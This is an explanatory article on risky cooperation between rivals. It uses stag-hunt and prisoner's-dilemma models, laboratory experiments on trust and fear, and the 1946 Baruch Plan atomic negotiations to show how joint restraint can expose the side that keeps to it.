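# Risky cooperation in technology governance: how joint restraint can expose the side that keeps to it

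## Why cooperation can be worth having and still be dangerous

Risky cooperation is cooperation between rivals that would benefit both if both kept to it, but taking steps towards it can leave one of them worse off than if they had never cooperated. This is an old problem in arms control. Most of the tools for analysing it come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance also study it, because AI may need limits that rivals can only set together.

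Suppose two states are developing a weapon against which neither has a defence. Both spend heavily and fear an accident or a war, and each would be safer if both stopped. If one stops first, it closes its laboratories, its engineers move to other work, and perhaps it lets in inspectors who learn how far its programme had progressed. If the other state then stops too, both have what they wanted. But if the other continues for another year, the state that stopped may face a finished weapon with nothing to counter it, which is worse than still being in the race. Each state can see this risk in stopping first, so both may keep racing even if neither is foolish or aggressive.

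Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) named this problem in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. They argued that cooperation, even when desirable in the abstract, can bring substantial strategic, diplomatic, political and technological losses to those who take steps towards it. They drew this lesson from the failed 1946 negotiations over atomic energy and addressed it to supporters of cooperation, who they thought would benefit from understanding the risks so they could reduce them.

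### Two games

How dangerous a halt is depends on how each side values four outcomes:

- C is a side's payoff from mutual restraint, when both hold back.
- T is its payoff from advancing while the rival holds back.
- R is its payoff from a race, when both advance.
- S is its payoff from holding back while the rival advances.

If T is larger than C, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. The table below uses T = 5, C = 4, R = 2 and S = 0. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the side choosing the row, and the second is the rival's.

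| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Advance | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A side that expects its rival to hold back does better by advancing (5 against 4), and so does a side that expects its rival to advance (2 against 0). Both therefore advance and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if both had held back. In a single round of this game, defection, meaning breaking, evading or exploiting an agreement, is the only rational choice. Trust makes no difference, because a side that was certain its rival would hold back would still advance to get 5 instead of 4.

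The other game comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which hunters choose between a stag and a hare. Jervis (1978) retold the story for international politics in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap the stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a hare, he gets a smaller meal and the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to hare, so C is larger than T, which makes the game a stag hunt. T is now 3, and the other three values are the same as above.

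| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Advance | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this game, neither side gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. A side that expects restraint does best by holding back (4 against 3), but a side that expects its rival to advance does best by advancing too (2 against 0). A race therefore also sustains itself once both sides expect it. For the hunters, a rabbit is worth about the same whoever else is chasing one. States differ in Jervis's ranking because being armed among the disarmed is better than being armed among the armed, so advancing alone (3) ranks above advancing together (2).

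Officials have reasoned along these lines without any game theory. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The writer concluded that, on balance, Britain should build. He had not considered the case in which neither country built, and Jervis thought this omission biased the whole analysis.

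### How much trust restraint requires

In a stag hunt each side's choice turns on how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. Call that probability p. A side that holds back gets C with probability p and S otherwise, so its expected payoff is pC + (1 − p)S. A side that advances can expect pT + (1 − p)R. Holding back is at least as good when

p(C − T) ≥ (1 − p)(R − S).

The left side is what restraint gains if the rival cooperates, weighted by the chance that it does. The right side is what restraint loses if the rival advances, weighted by the chance of that. Solving for p gives the required trust, the lowest probability of the rival's cooperating at which cooperation is worth the risk:

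p* = (R − S) / ((R − S) + (C − T)).

With C = 4, T = 3, R = 2 and S = 0, a side should cooperate only if it thinks the probability that its rival will cooperate is above 2 / (2 + 1), or 2/3. A side that puts this probability at 60 per cent should race, even though it prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome and thinks its rival will probably cooperate.

Required trust rises if the loss from exploitation gets worse, even when the values of mutual restraint and the race stay the same. With S = −6, required trust is 8 / (8 + 1), or 8/9, so each side can accept at most a one-in-nine chance that the other will break the agreement, down from one in three. With S = −97, it is 99 per cent. To bring required trust back down to 2/3 when S is −6, mutual restraint would have to be worth 7 to each side instead of 4. Pointing out a treaty's benefits may therefore do little to reassure a government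 that fears being exploited.

Jervis thought that fear of exploitation drives these situations more than anything else. A hunter who will starve if he misses today's meal is likely to leave his post, even if he prefers venison and greatly trusts his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could safely wait until a troublemaker on the Continent had shown his intentions. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would be in grave danger by the time an aggressor's aims were plain, so its ministers wanted to intervene early and often. Two groups may also disagree about S, the payoff to the side that is exploited, in the same situation. American opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb believed that the United States could survive a temporary Soviet lead, whereas its advocates thought that such a lead would mean near-certain catastrophe.

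Starting again from the first set of numbers, a one-point change in any of the four payoffs can lower required trust from 2/3 to 1/2: raising C to 5, lowering T to 2, lowering R to 1 or raising S to 1. Jervis described the same four changes in words and added a fifth, which is anything that makes each side expect the other to cooperate. In one of his examples, a state deliberately makes its rival less vulnerable. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both countries would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, because a rival with less to fear from a first strike has less reason to strike early.

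When p* is above 1/2, game theorists call the race risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for a side that has no idea what its rival will do and so puts even odds on the rival racing or holding back. When p* is below 1/2, mutual restraint is risk-dominant. In both worked examples p* is above 1/2, so each side will race unless it has some positive reason to expect the other to hold back, even though each prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome.

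Peace requires each state to trust the other, however. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, treat p as the chance that the rival is a normal state with stag-hunt preferences rather than a "bad" one that always advances. Suppose state B is certain that state A is normal, but A sees a 40 per cent chance that B is bad. If A must be at least 2/3 sure that B is normal before it will hold back, A will advance. B knows this, so it must advance too. In their model, a race also remains possible no matter how high the trust is, because two normal states that both expect a race will both advance.

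The structure also changes if a race is so destructive that R falls below S. Each side would then rather be exploited than have both advance. If C is still below T, this is the game of Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will never back down. Both sides fear a race most, but the side that can more credibly threaten one may extract concessions from the other.

### The security dilemma

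Jervis considered states worse placed than Rousseau's hunters, and his best-known reason is the security dilemma: many of the means by which a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. A householder who puts bars on his windows alarms nobody but burglars. Britain between the wars needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid coasts and cut off the trade and colonies of others. Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that nobody wanted them to be insecure, and he may well have meant it, but the ships were there all the same. (Some authors keep the term for rivals in a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky after him, apply it to states that would prefer to live in peace.)

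The dilemma is worst when leaders do not notice it. At a 1949 Senate hearing on the North Atlantic Treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that a nation had no cause to fear the alliance unless it was contemplating aggression. Anyone who accepts that will take a rival's protest as a sign of aggressive intent. The rival arms in response, which seems to confirm the suspicion. Each side's estimate of p then falls, although neither has changed its aims.

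A government can also make the opposite mistake. In the 1930s British leaders, who had concluded from the First World War that fear leads to war, mistook Hitler for a man with limited grievances and tried to reassure him. Jervis takes both errors seriously. No formula for p* protects against either, because the formula takes p as given and the government has got p wrong.

Scholars still dispute how much conflict comes from mistaken fear and how much from real aggression. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that a state can earn trust through costly signals, provided that trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. A signal is informative if an aggressor would find it too dangerous to imitate. In later work he concluded that tragic spirals between states that only want security probably make up a small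 share of conflicts, and a smaller one as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky answer that his result comes from a game with one round. When states interact repeatedly and one side cannot tell whether the other has misread its actions, a single misreading can start a long conflict, and such conflicts can remain common even when misreadings are very rare. This objection seems serious for software and secret research, which outsiders find hard to observe.

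### Repeated play and the ability to answer

In the games so far, each side chooses without seeing the other's move. Suppose instead that one side moves first and the other sees the move and responds. With the first stag-hunt payoffs, a side that opens by advancing will meet an advance in reply and get 2, never 3. A side that opens with restraint gets 4 if its rival reciprocates and 0 if not. Opening with restraint is therefore worthwhile once p reaches 1/2, compared with 2/3 when both sides choose simultaneously. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this benefit depends on accurate observation. With these payoffs, if the rival will mistake restraint for an advance more than a quarter of the time, and will respond by advancing, opening with restraint requires a higher p than simultaneous choice does.

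Repetition can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that the two sides in the first table meet every year, that each values next year's payoff at a fraction d of this year's, and that each will hold back until the other defects and then race every year after that. A side that keeps holding back gets 4 a year, while a side that defects gets 5 once and 2 a year from then on. Holding back pays if d is at least (T − C) / (T − R), which here is 1/3. Any government that cares moderately about the future would meet that condition.

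But the result assumes that the victim notices at once and can still respond. If cheating stays hidden for n years, the cheater collects 5 in each of them, and keeping the agreement is the better choice only if d raised to the power n is at least 1/3. A government that values next year's payoff at nine tenths of this year's would therefore gain from cheating only if it could hide it for at least eleven years. A decisive defection is worse. If a year's head start gives the cheater an advantage that the victim can never undo, the cheater gets 5 every year instead of 4, and it does better by cheating however much it values the future, because the victim can no longer threaten it with a renewed race. A proposal such as a pause in frontier AI therefore has to leave a response window, meaning enough time for the victim to act between detecting the cheating and the point of no return.

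All of this depends on being able to tell cooperation from defection, as Oye (1985) recognised in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that each side should also know what the other has seen. If both can tell when an act of restraint has been mistaken for an advance, two normal states will eventually learn each other's character and settle into peace. If only the observer sees the garbled signal, the other side takes the observer's hostile response for unprovoked aggression, and the two can end up in permanent conflict.

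Jervis suggested using inspection to give warning of betrayal, and splitting one large exchange into many small ones so that the loss from any single betrayal is small compared with the value of continuing to cooperate. He cautioned that inspectors may establish what a state is doing now but cannot guarantee what it will want later.

### The commitment problem

That last difficulty can arise without mistrust or error. Two sides may know each other's aims perfectly and both prefer mutual restraint on the day they sign, with C at 4 and T at 3. Then, during the halt, the weaker side recovers, or a technical advance makes a quick dash more rewarding, and T rises to 5. Keeping the promise is no longer in that side's interest, even though its terms have not changed. This is the commitment problem, which Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* made one of the standard explanations of why states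 fight when a bargain would have served both better.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how an expected shift in power can lead to war. A side that is weak now but will be strong later has to buy off its stronger rival, and can do so only by promising a share of what comes later. Once it has grown strong, it may prefer to break that promise, and it certainly will if the shift in power is large and fast enough. The rival foresees this and uses its strength while it still has it, which may lead to a preventive war that neither side wanted. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at Glance, says both states know that the rising state's guarantee "would be worthless once the rising state achieves a dominant position".

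A halt in a technology race can create such a shift by itself. The leader has the most work to stop, and the follower can use the time to close the gap by means the agreement does not cover. A leader who expects this may refuse a halt that would benefit both sides at today's balance of power, even if the follower is sincere.

The usual remedy is to deter reneging or make it impossible. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) lists reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware among the ways to do this. It gives the example of a driver who would let another car cut across his lane if the other driver could commit to moving on rather than staying in front of him. Another example is a pandemic, when governments come under great pressure to break earlier agreements to share medical supplies. Contracts work well within a country because courts enforce them, but no such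 court enforces agreements between states. As Jervis pointed out, a leader cannot even bind a successor.

### Five ways in which cooperation does harm

Secret cheating is the most familiar danger. One side signs and holds back, believing that both are doing so, while its rival continues the work in a hidden laboratory. The false belief adds to the harm, because a side that knew it was in a race would at least keep competing. Negotiators therefore ask for verification, which lets each side check that the other is keeping to the agreement.

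Even if nobody cheats, a side can also be exposed during the transition, the period between the first concession and when the agreement fully binds both sides. Concessions come in some order, and whoever gives up the more valuable thing first is vulnerable until the other side follows. If the other side leaves before then, it may break no rule. Zaidi and Dafoe count this among the basic obstacles to arms control and found it in the 1946 negotiations. They add that the two sides may disagree about how strong each of them is and how much each stage is worth. If so, one side will see a trap in an order that the other thinks is balanced.

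Openness can reveal information that helps an attacker. To confirm that a site is idle, inspectors must learn where it is and what it contains, which is also what the planner of an air strike needs to know. This knowledge lowers S for the inspected side even if the inspectors report truthfully and the agreement holds for years, because nobody can take the knowledge back. A state may have to reveal more in order to prove more, a conflict known as the transparency–security trade-off. Access can also enable sabotage. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) mentions the risk that a partner will plant a backdoor, a concealed way into a system, in jointly built infrastructure.

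Leakage is the passing of useful capability or secrets to a rival as a side effect of cooperation. It can happen even when both sides begin in good faith, as long as the shared knowledge has more than one use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers, which makes the models both safer and more capable. Joint safety research may make everyone's systems more capable, or it may help the follower more than the leader. In the second case, the leader has contributed to its partner's progress and will face a closer race if the arrangement breaks down.

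Finally, a government can lose bargaining power or political standing, even before any agreement is reached. A side that offers cooperation first reveals how much it wants a deal, which encourages the other to demand more. A weapon gives its owner less diplomatic leverage while the owner is discussing whether to give it up. Allies take offence at talks that leave them out. A public that has been led to hope for an agreement may blame its own government when none arrives. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, this is why American officials in 1946 took care to ensure that the Soviet Union would be blamed if the talks failed.

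## Laboratory experiments on trust, fear and gradual cooperation

Required trust determines the best choice for a player who acts only on calculation. Real people may be more trusting or more easily frightened than such a player. Economists and psychologists have tested this for decades by having volunteers, mostly students, play these games for money.

### Stag hunts with strangers

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, compared three games that all had a required trust of 4/5 but differed in the cost of a wrong choice. Each game had 64 players, who met a randomly drawn partner in each of 75 rounds. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, later pooled these data with those of seven other experiments. The table gives the payoffs and the share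 of players who chose stag, which corresponds to holding back. (The shares for the low-cost game include 64 players from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs.)

| Cost of a wrong choice | C | T | R | S | Chose stag, round 1 | Chose stag, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 | 42 | 12 | 0 | 75% | 71% |
| Middle | 45 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 70% | 55% |
| High | 45 | 35 | 40 | 0 | 53% | 31% |

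The three games required the same level of trust but turned out differently, so required trust was not all that mattered. In each game, fewer than four players in five opened with stag, so hare was the better choice on average. In the low-cost game, hare's first-round advantage was less than 1 point, which a player might never notice. In the high-cost game, it was more than 13 points, and players abandoned stag quickly.

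Hare is also safer in the high-cost game, where it pays 35 or 40 depending on the partner's choice, than in the low-cost game, where it can pay as little as 12 or as much as 42. In *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, Dubois and colleagues (2012) tested the effects of cost and risk separately. When they raised the cost of a wrong choice but kept the relative riskiness of stag and hare constant, players chose stag about as often as before. When they made hare relatively safer without changing the cost, many more players chose hare. They also confirmed that higher costs make people react more to what earlier partners have done. These results suggest that a race is most tempting when its outcome depends little on what the rival does.

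Across all eight experiments, with 970 players, people chose stag more often when required trust was lower. But risk dominance, which depends on whether required trust is above or below 1/2, poorly predicted what any single group would do. Where hare was risk-dominant, the share of players choosing stag by the eighth round ranged from 0% to 100% across sessions.

Dal Bó and colleagues then ran a broader test in which seventy students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once for 15 rounds, never meeting the same partner twice. Mutual stag always paid 90 points and mutual hare 60, while the payoffs when players chose differently, T and S, varied. One randomly chosen game counted for money, at $35 per 100 points. The share choosing stag rose from 84 to 97 per cent in the game with the lowest required trust, 0.24, and fell from 40 to 9 per cent in the game with the highest, 0.91. Results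 were less orderly between these extremes. At a required trust of 0.47, the share fell from 59 to 40 per cent even though stag was risk-dominant. At 0.43, it passed 90 per cent in one session and dropped below 20 in another with the same rules and payoffs.

A general dislike of gambling does not seem to explain the caution. Another 70 students played for lottery tickets, a method that gives even a risk-averse player no reason to avoid a gamble in points, and they behaved much the same. Context mattered more, as stag became common when other students played just one of the 16 games, with a required trust of 0.62, whereas it had fallen to 20 per cent in the 16-game version. The experimenters first suspected that 16 games were harder to think about, but the lower rates did not return when students played a single game with more options.

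### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of the previous section (T = 5, C = 4, R = 2, S = 0), two sides could sustain cooperation if each valued next year's payoff at a third or more of this year's. S plays no part in that condition, because it takes for granted that the other side will start by cooperating. Suppose instead that a player puts even odds on the other's either always defecting or cooperating until betrayed. Starting with cooperation is then worthwhile only if d, the weight on the next round, is at least

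(T − C + R − S) / (T − S).

With these payoffs, the threshold is 3/5. If S falls to −6, it rises to 9/11, while the threshold from the older condition stays at 1/3. Experimenters call cooperation risk-dominant in the repeated game when d exceeds the higher of the two thresholds.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, re-analysed the original data of 15 papers to see which threshold matters. The data covered 2,415 players and 32 combinations of payoffs and d. In the laboratory d is the chance that the game continues for another round, so a game with d = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average. Players kept one partner for a whole game, saw every move, and played at least seven games. (Most of the players came from the two researchers' own experiments, but the main results held in everyone else's data.)

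When cooperation was risk-dominant, 54 per cent of players cooperated in the first round of their first game and 63 per cent in the first round of their fifteenth. When it was not, the share fell from 36 to 20 per cent. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when cooperation was possible in theory but not risk-dominant, it was about as rare as in games with a single round. A government that relies on a treaty's long-run value to make both sides comply is assuming that they will cooperate once cooperation is possible in theory, but people in the laboratory did not cooperate reliably until conditions were well past the point where it became risk-dominant.

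Even passing the higher threshold did not guarantee cooperation. Cooperation was risk-dominant in two experiments with d = 0.875. When the loss from being exploited was a third of the gain from mutual cooperation, 86 per cent of players opened their seventh game by cooperating. When the loss was three and a half times the gain, only about a third did.

Players also had to learn that the future mattered. For one typical set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising d, the probability of another round, from about 0.1 to about 0.9 would increase cooperation by 13 percentage points in a player's first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth. Governments negotiating over a new weapon are usually playing their first game, so the first-game estimate may be the better guide to how they will behave.

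### Fear and greed

A side may defect because it hopes to exploit the other or because it expects to be exploited. The first motive, greed, requires T to be larger than C. The second, fear, requires R to be larger than S, so that advancing is the better response to a rival who advances. Both motives are present in a prisoner's dilemma, so it is hard to tell from a defection alone which one led to it.

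Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game that removes greed as a motive for attacking. Two strangers each start with 1,500 yen and have 60 seconds to press a button. If neither presses, both keep everything. The first to press pays 100 yen, costs the other 1,000 and disables the other's button. A successful attacker ends up with 1,400 yen, less than if nobody had attacked. Almost half the players pressed. In a second version, only one of the two could press, so that player had nothing to fear, and one person in 26 attacked. Spite would have motivated attacks equally in both versions, so fear must account for nearly all of the difference.

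That fear was reasonable. If both players try to press and are equally likely to be first, each can expect 950 yen, and required trust is 9/11. A player who thought the chance of being attacked was above 18 per cent therefore did better to attack, and the actual chance was well above that.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) repeated the two-sided game with 176 students at Hokkaido University, who played one round each. This time players started with 1,000 yen and lost 500 if attacked, which lowered the required trust to 2/3. The attack rate was 19 per cent, low enough that holding back was now the better choice. The two studies differed in other details, so the payoffs may not explain the whole fall in attacks. The researchers also grouped the students by whether they preferred Klee or Kandinsky. Players attacked members of the other group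 exactly as often as their own, much as in 2013.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2021), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, simulated an arms race by putting 228 Monash University students into fixed pairs for 13 rounds. Each player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars a round from a lottery and could spend 1 dollar on a "rocket", which the instructions called a token. A strike cost 1.50 dollars. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all past earnings and 90 per cent of future ones. If the two had equal numbers, both suffered this loss. A strike won no money, so players who cared only about money, and knew this of each other, would never have armed or attacked.

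| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Each player sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Rockets hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| The same head start, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

In the first version, one player got ahead in 17 pairs. Nine of those leaders struck at once, and four struck later. Abbink and colleagues attribute most strikes to fear of what the other player might do next, but three of the 13 came in the final round, when the leader had nothing left to fear, so those three look like spite. Some leaders may also have struck to avoid paying for more rockets, so this game does not isolate fear as well as the button game does.

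Hiding the rockets kept the peace, but players spent about as much on the race as when the rockets were visible. A gap in strength opened in 16 pairs, but none of those players could see it and none of the pairs fought. A player who could see that the other was weaker usually attacked, which illustrates the security side of the transparency–security trade-off. The experiment included no agreement to verify, so it does not measure how much undetected cheating secrecy would allow.

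A small head start was enough to make strikes common, and 15 of the 21 strikes in that version came when the players were only half a rocket apart. Seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace had a gap of at least one and a half rockets, so the leader could let the other player buy a rocket and still be ahead. Adding trade, which gave each pair 7 dollars a round to divide if they could agree, cut strikes by more than half, apparently because a strike also ended the trading.

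*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested the commitment problem directly. A declining player had to accept an offer or fight a rival who would be stronger in the next stage. Players fought less often when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could make a binding promise, as Powell's theory predicts. Communication and repeated meetings also reduced fighting.

### Starting small

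When fear of a large loss keeps people from cooperating, starting with smaller stakes can help only through what each side learns. Shrinking all four payoffs by the same factor doesn't change the required trust, p*, because p* is a ratio.

In a stag hunt with C = 4, T = 3, R = 2 and S = 0, a side that puts the chance of its rival cooperating at 60 per cent should advance at full scale, for an expected payoff of 2.6 against 2.4 from holding back. If the two sides first play a trial at a tenth of the stakes, holding back in the trial lowers the side's expected payoff there by 0.02 compared with advancing. If the trial shows for certain how the rival will behave later, the side can then hold back if the rival will cooperate and advance if it won't, which raises its expected payoff in the full game from 2.6 to 3.2.

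Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, tested gradual cooperation in groups that succeeded only if every member contributed. Some groups faced high stakes from the start, some began with low stakes and jumped to high ones after a few rounds, and others moved up gradually. The gradual groups coordinated best once the stakes were high. The groups that jumped had also started small, so the size of each later step must matter too. The researchers also found support for a model in which players revise their beliefs about one another after each round. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, reached a similar result for software agents, which can begin by risking very little and then risk what they have earned from earlier cooperation.

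But a rival planning a later betrayal can also behave well while little is at stake. The example above leaves out this problem because I assumed that the trial would show whether the rival could be trusted.

Kydd's argument about costly signals implies that an act of restraint is weak evidence of trustworthiness if it sacrifices little. The stakes therefore have to rise for cooperation to be informative, but this also increases the loss if the rival was waiting for a better chance to defect. There may be no small first step when a side must hand over a capability whole, such as a design secret.

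The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that one superpower could begin reducing tension without waiting for a treaty. It would announce a limited concession, carry it out on schedule and invite the other side to reply in kind. It would keep enough nuclear force to deter an attack, and would make larger concessions only if the other side reciprocated. Osgood called this graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. Limiting each concession keeps S tolerable, and announcing it makes restraint harder to mistake for weakness or accident. Ye and colleagues' result supports the plan's gradual steps. Their experiment did not test the announcement or having one side go first, because all the players chose at the same time.

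### From students to governments

Abbink notes in a survey of conflict experiments that laboratory researchers can change one factor and hold the rest constant, but that the artificial setting may weaken conclusions about the outside world. The direction of an effect, such as more attacks when one side is slightly ahead, is therefore more likely to hold outside the laboratory than the exact percentages.

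Players in the arms race game took home about 31 Australian dollars on average, and nobody knows whether a leader who could lose a country would be more cautious about striking or more afraid of waiting. The players also knew the payoffs, while governments have to guess theirs and their advisers may disagree, as American advisers did over the hydrogen bomb. In the repeated games, players could see every defection by the next round, but a secret weapons programme is meant to hide defection from the other side.

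Governments also differ from individuals. They have specialists, time to deliberate and ways to talk to the other side, which might help them cooperate. But Mifune and colleagues cite earlier research in which people expected groups to be more competitive than individuals, and defected defensively more often in prisoner's dilemmas between groups than in those between individuals. If the same holds for states, cooperation between them will be harder to start than these experiments suggest.

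## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and the order of concessions

In 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Unlike players in laboratory games, who choose at the same moment and have the same kind of thing to give up, the two governments had different things to give up, and one of them had to go first. Between November 1945 and June 1946, American officials wrote a series of plans that gradually settled the order.

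### From three stages to a world authority

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it, but his memorandum did not explain how the two countries would get from secrecy to control. Vannevar Bush, who headed American wartime research, proposed a way a year later. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had returned from abroad in autumn 1945 disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon, according to a history by OSTI, the technical information office of the US Department of Energy. On 3 November, a week before Truman was to meet the British and Canadian prime ministers, Byrnes asked Bush for a policy paper.

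Bush proposed three stages. First, a United Nations agency would spread scientific information, and scientists would get free access to basic research. Next, the UN would set up inspections while countries gradually exchanged information about their raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret practical know-how. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only after these two stages.

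The stages soon caused trouble in Washington. A December 1945 State Department version let a later stage begin before an earlier one was complete, and Byrnes omitted key passages about the stages from the proposal he presented in Moscow. This upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back. He had also excluded powerful sceptics in Congress from the work, and they undermined him for it. Stalin nevertheless agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, to prepare an American position, partly to keep atomic diplomacy in his own department.

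Acheson's committee gave the main work to five consultants: the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, recalled that they began with very different views and expected only to list alternatives. After a month of study, they agreed on the essentials of a single plan. Most people call the report *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after the two chairmen.

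### What the authority would have owned

The consultants did not think inspection alone could work. A police force of inspectors would have had to watch national atomic industries that only a promise restrained from making bombs. They wanted an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own and run everything dangerous itself:

- all uranium and thorium mines, and the refining of the ore;
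- all plants that produced fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium that can explode;
- its own reactors and research centres, including research on atomic explosives.

Countries and private firms could still run power plants and do research, under the authority's licence and inspection. Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that the authority also had to be at the forefront of the science, because officials who only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat.

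Giving the authority sole ownership of uranium mines makes cheating easier to prove, because any national mine is then a violation. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine must still work out what the ore is for.

The consultants also planned for the possibility that the arrangement might collapse. The authority would spread its plants among countries in a strategic balance, so that a government that seized the plants on its soil would reveal its intentions while other countries still had plants of their own. The consultants wanted to guarantee those countries time to respond.

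That window depended partly on a technical assumption that proved false. The authority would supply power plants with "denatured" fuel, mixed with another isotope, or variant, of the same element so that it could produce power but not easily explode. The consultants admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse the process. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, attacked the idea as soon as the report came out. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this kind of denaturing is not technically possible. Civilian power plants would therefore have held material closer to weapons use than the plan assumed, and a country that seized the plants on its territory could have had a bomb sooner.

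### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan at the UN. Baruch was acceptable to Congress and conservatives, and he refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for other people's report. His version of the plan returned much of the mining and refining to private industry, under licence and inspection. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto and which might include atomic attack. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that, besides vanity and a liking for private enterprise, his motives may have included limiting the American loss if the plan failed or the Soviet Union reneged.

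On 19 June, five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first agree never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy their existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of atomic information and another would see that countries kept the agreement. Both would work under the Security Council, where the veto still applied. According to OSTI, Gromyko wanted governments to consider enforcement only once the ban was in force.

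### Who could leave, and when

The consultants left most of the timetable to negotiation. They insisted only that the authority begin with raw materials, because it could control nothing else until it knew where the uranium was. But their chapter on the transition and the Acheson committee's covering letter set out a rough sequence for handing over secrets and plants. The table follows that sequence, and its judgements about who would gain by leaving are inferences from the sequence's terms.

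| Stage | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up | What each side learns | Who gains by leaving at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks at the UN | Some secret theory, mostly about peaceful uses | Nothing material | Soviet scientists learn theory that might save them up to a year; Americans learn little | The Soviet Union, slightly |
| 2. The authority surveys and takes over raw materials | Control of its ore, and most remaining scientific secrets | Control of its ore, and the secrecy of its territory | Americans learn where Soviet ore is and perhaps how far the Soviet programme has got; Soviet officials learn how much ore America has bought up | The United States, which still has its bombs and plants |
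| 3. The authority takes over production | The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and industrial know-how | Any plants of its own | Soviet engineers learn how to produce fissionable material; Americans see the Soviet plants | The United States at first, but less so as the authority builds plants elsewhere |
| 4. The authority takes over explosives | The Los Alamos laboratory, the design of the bomb and, at a date left open, the bombs | The option of building its own bomb | The authority's international staff learn to make a bomb | The United States until it hands over its bombs; after that neither side, if the plants are evenly spread |

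The United States would take the risk at the first stage, and Acheson's committee tried to estimate it. The committee thought the first disclosures might save as much as a year for a country otherwise able to build a bomb within five years, but it seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could build one that quickly. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after the committee wrote this.

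From the second stage on, the Soviet Union bears most of the risk. The consultants meant to reassure Americans when they wrote that, if the effort collapsed during the transition, "the United States will at all times be in a favorable position". The State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could read that sentence too and conclude that their country would be at a disadvantage if the plan broke down at any stage before the last.

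Baruch's opening survey made the imbalance worse, because the Soviet Union would have revealed secret information before the United States had to give anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have abandoned the process partway through and lost little.

Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same objection inside the government. He thought the Soviet Union held only two cards: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases covering half the globe. Wallace wrote that Baruch wanted to see both cards at once, and that "after we have seen her cards we will decide whether we want to continue".

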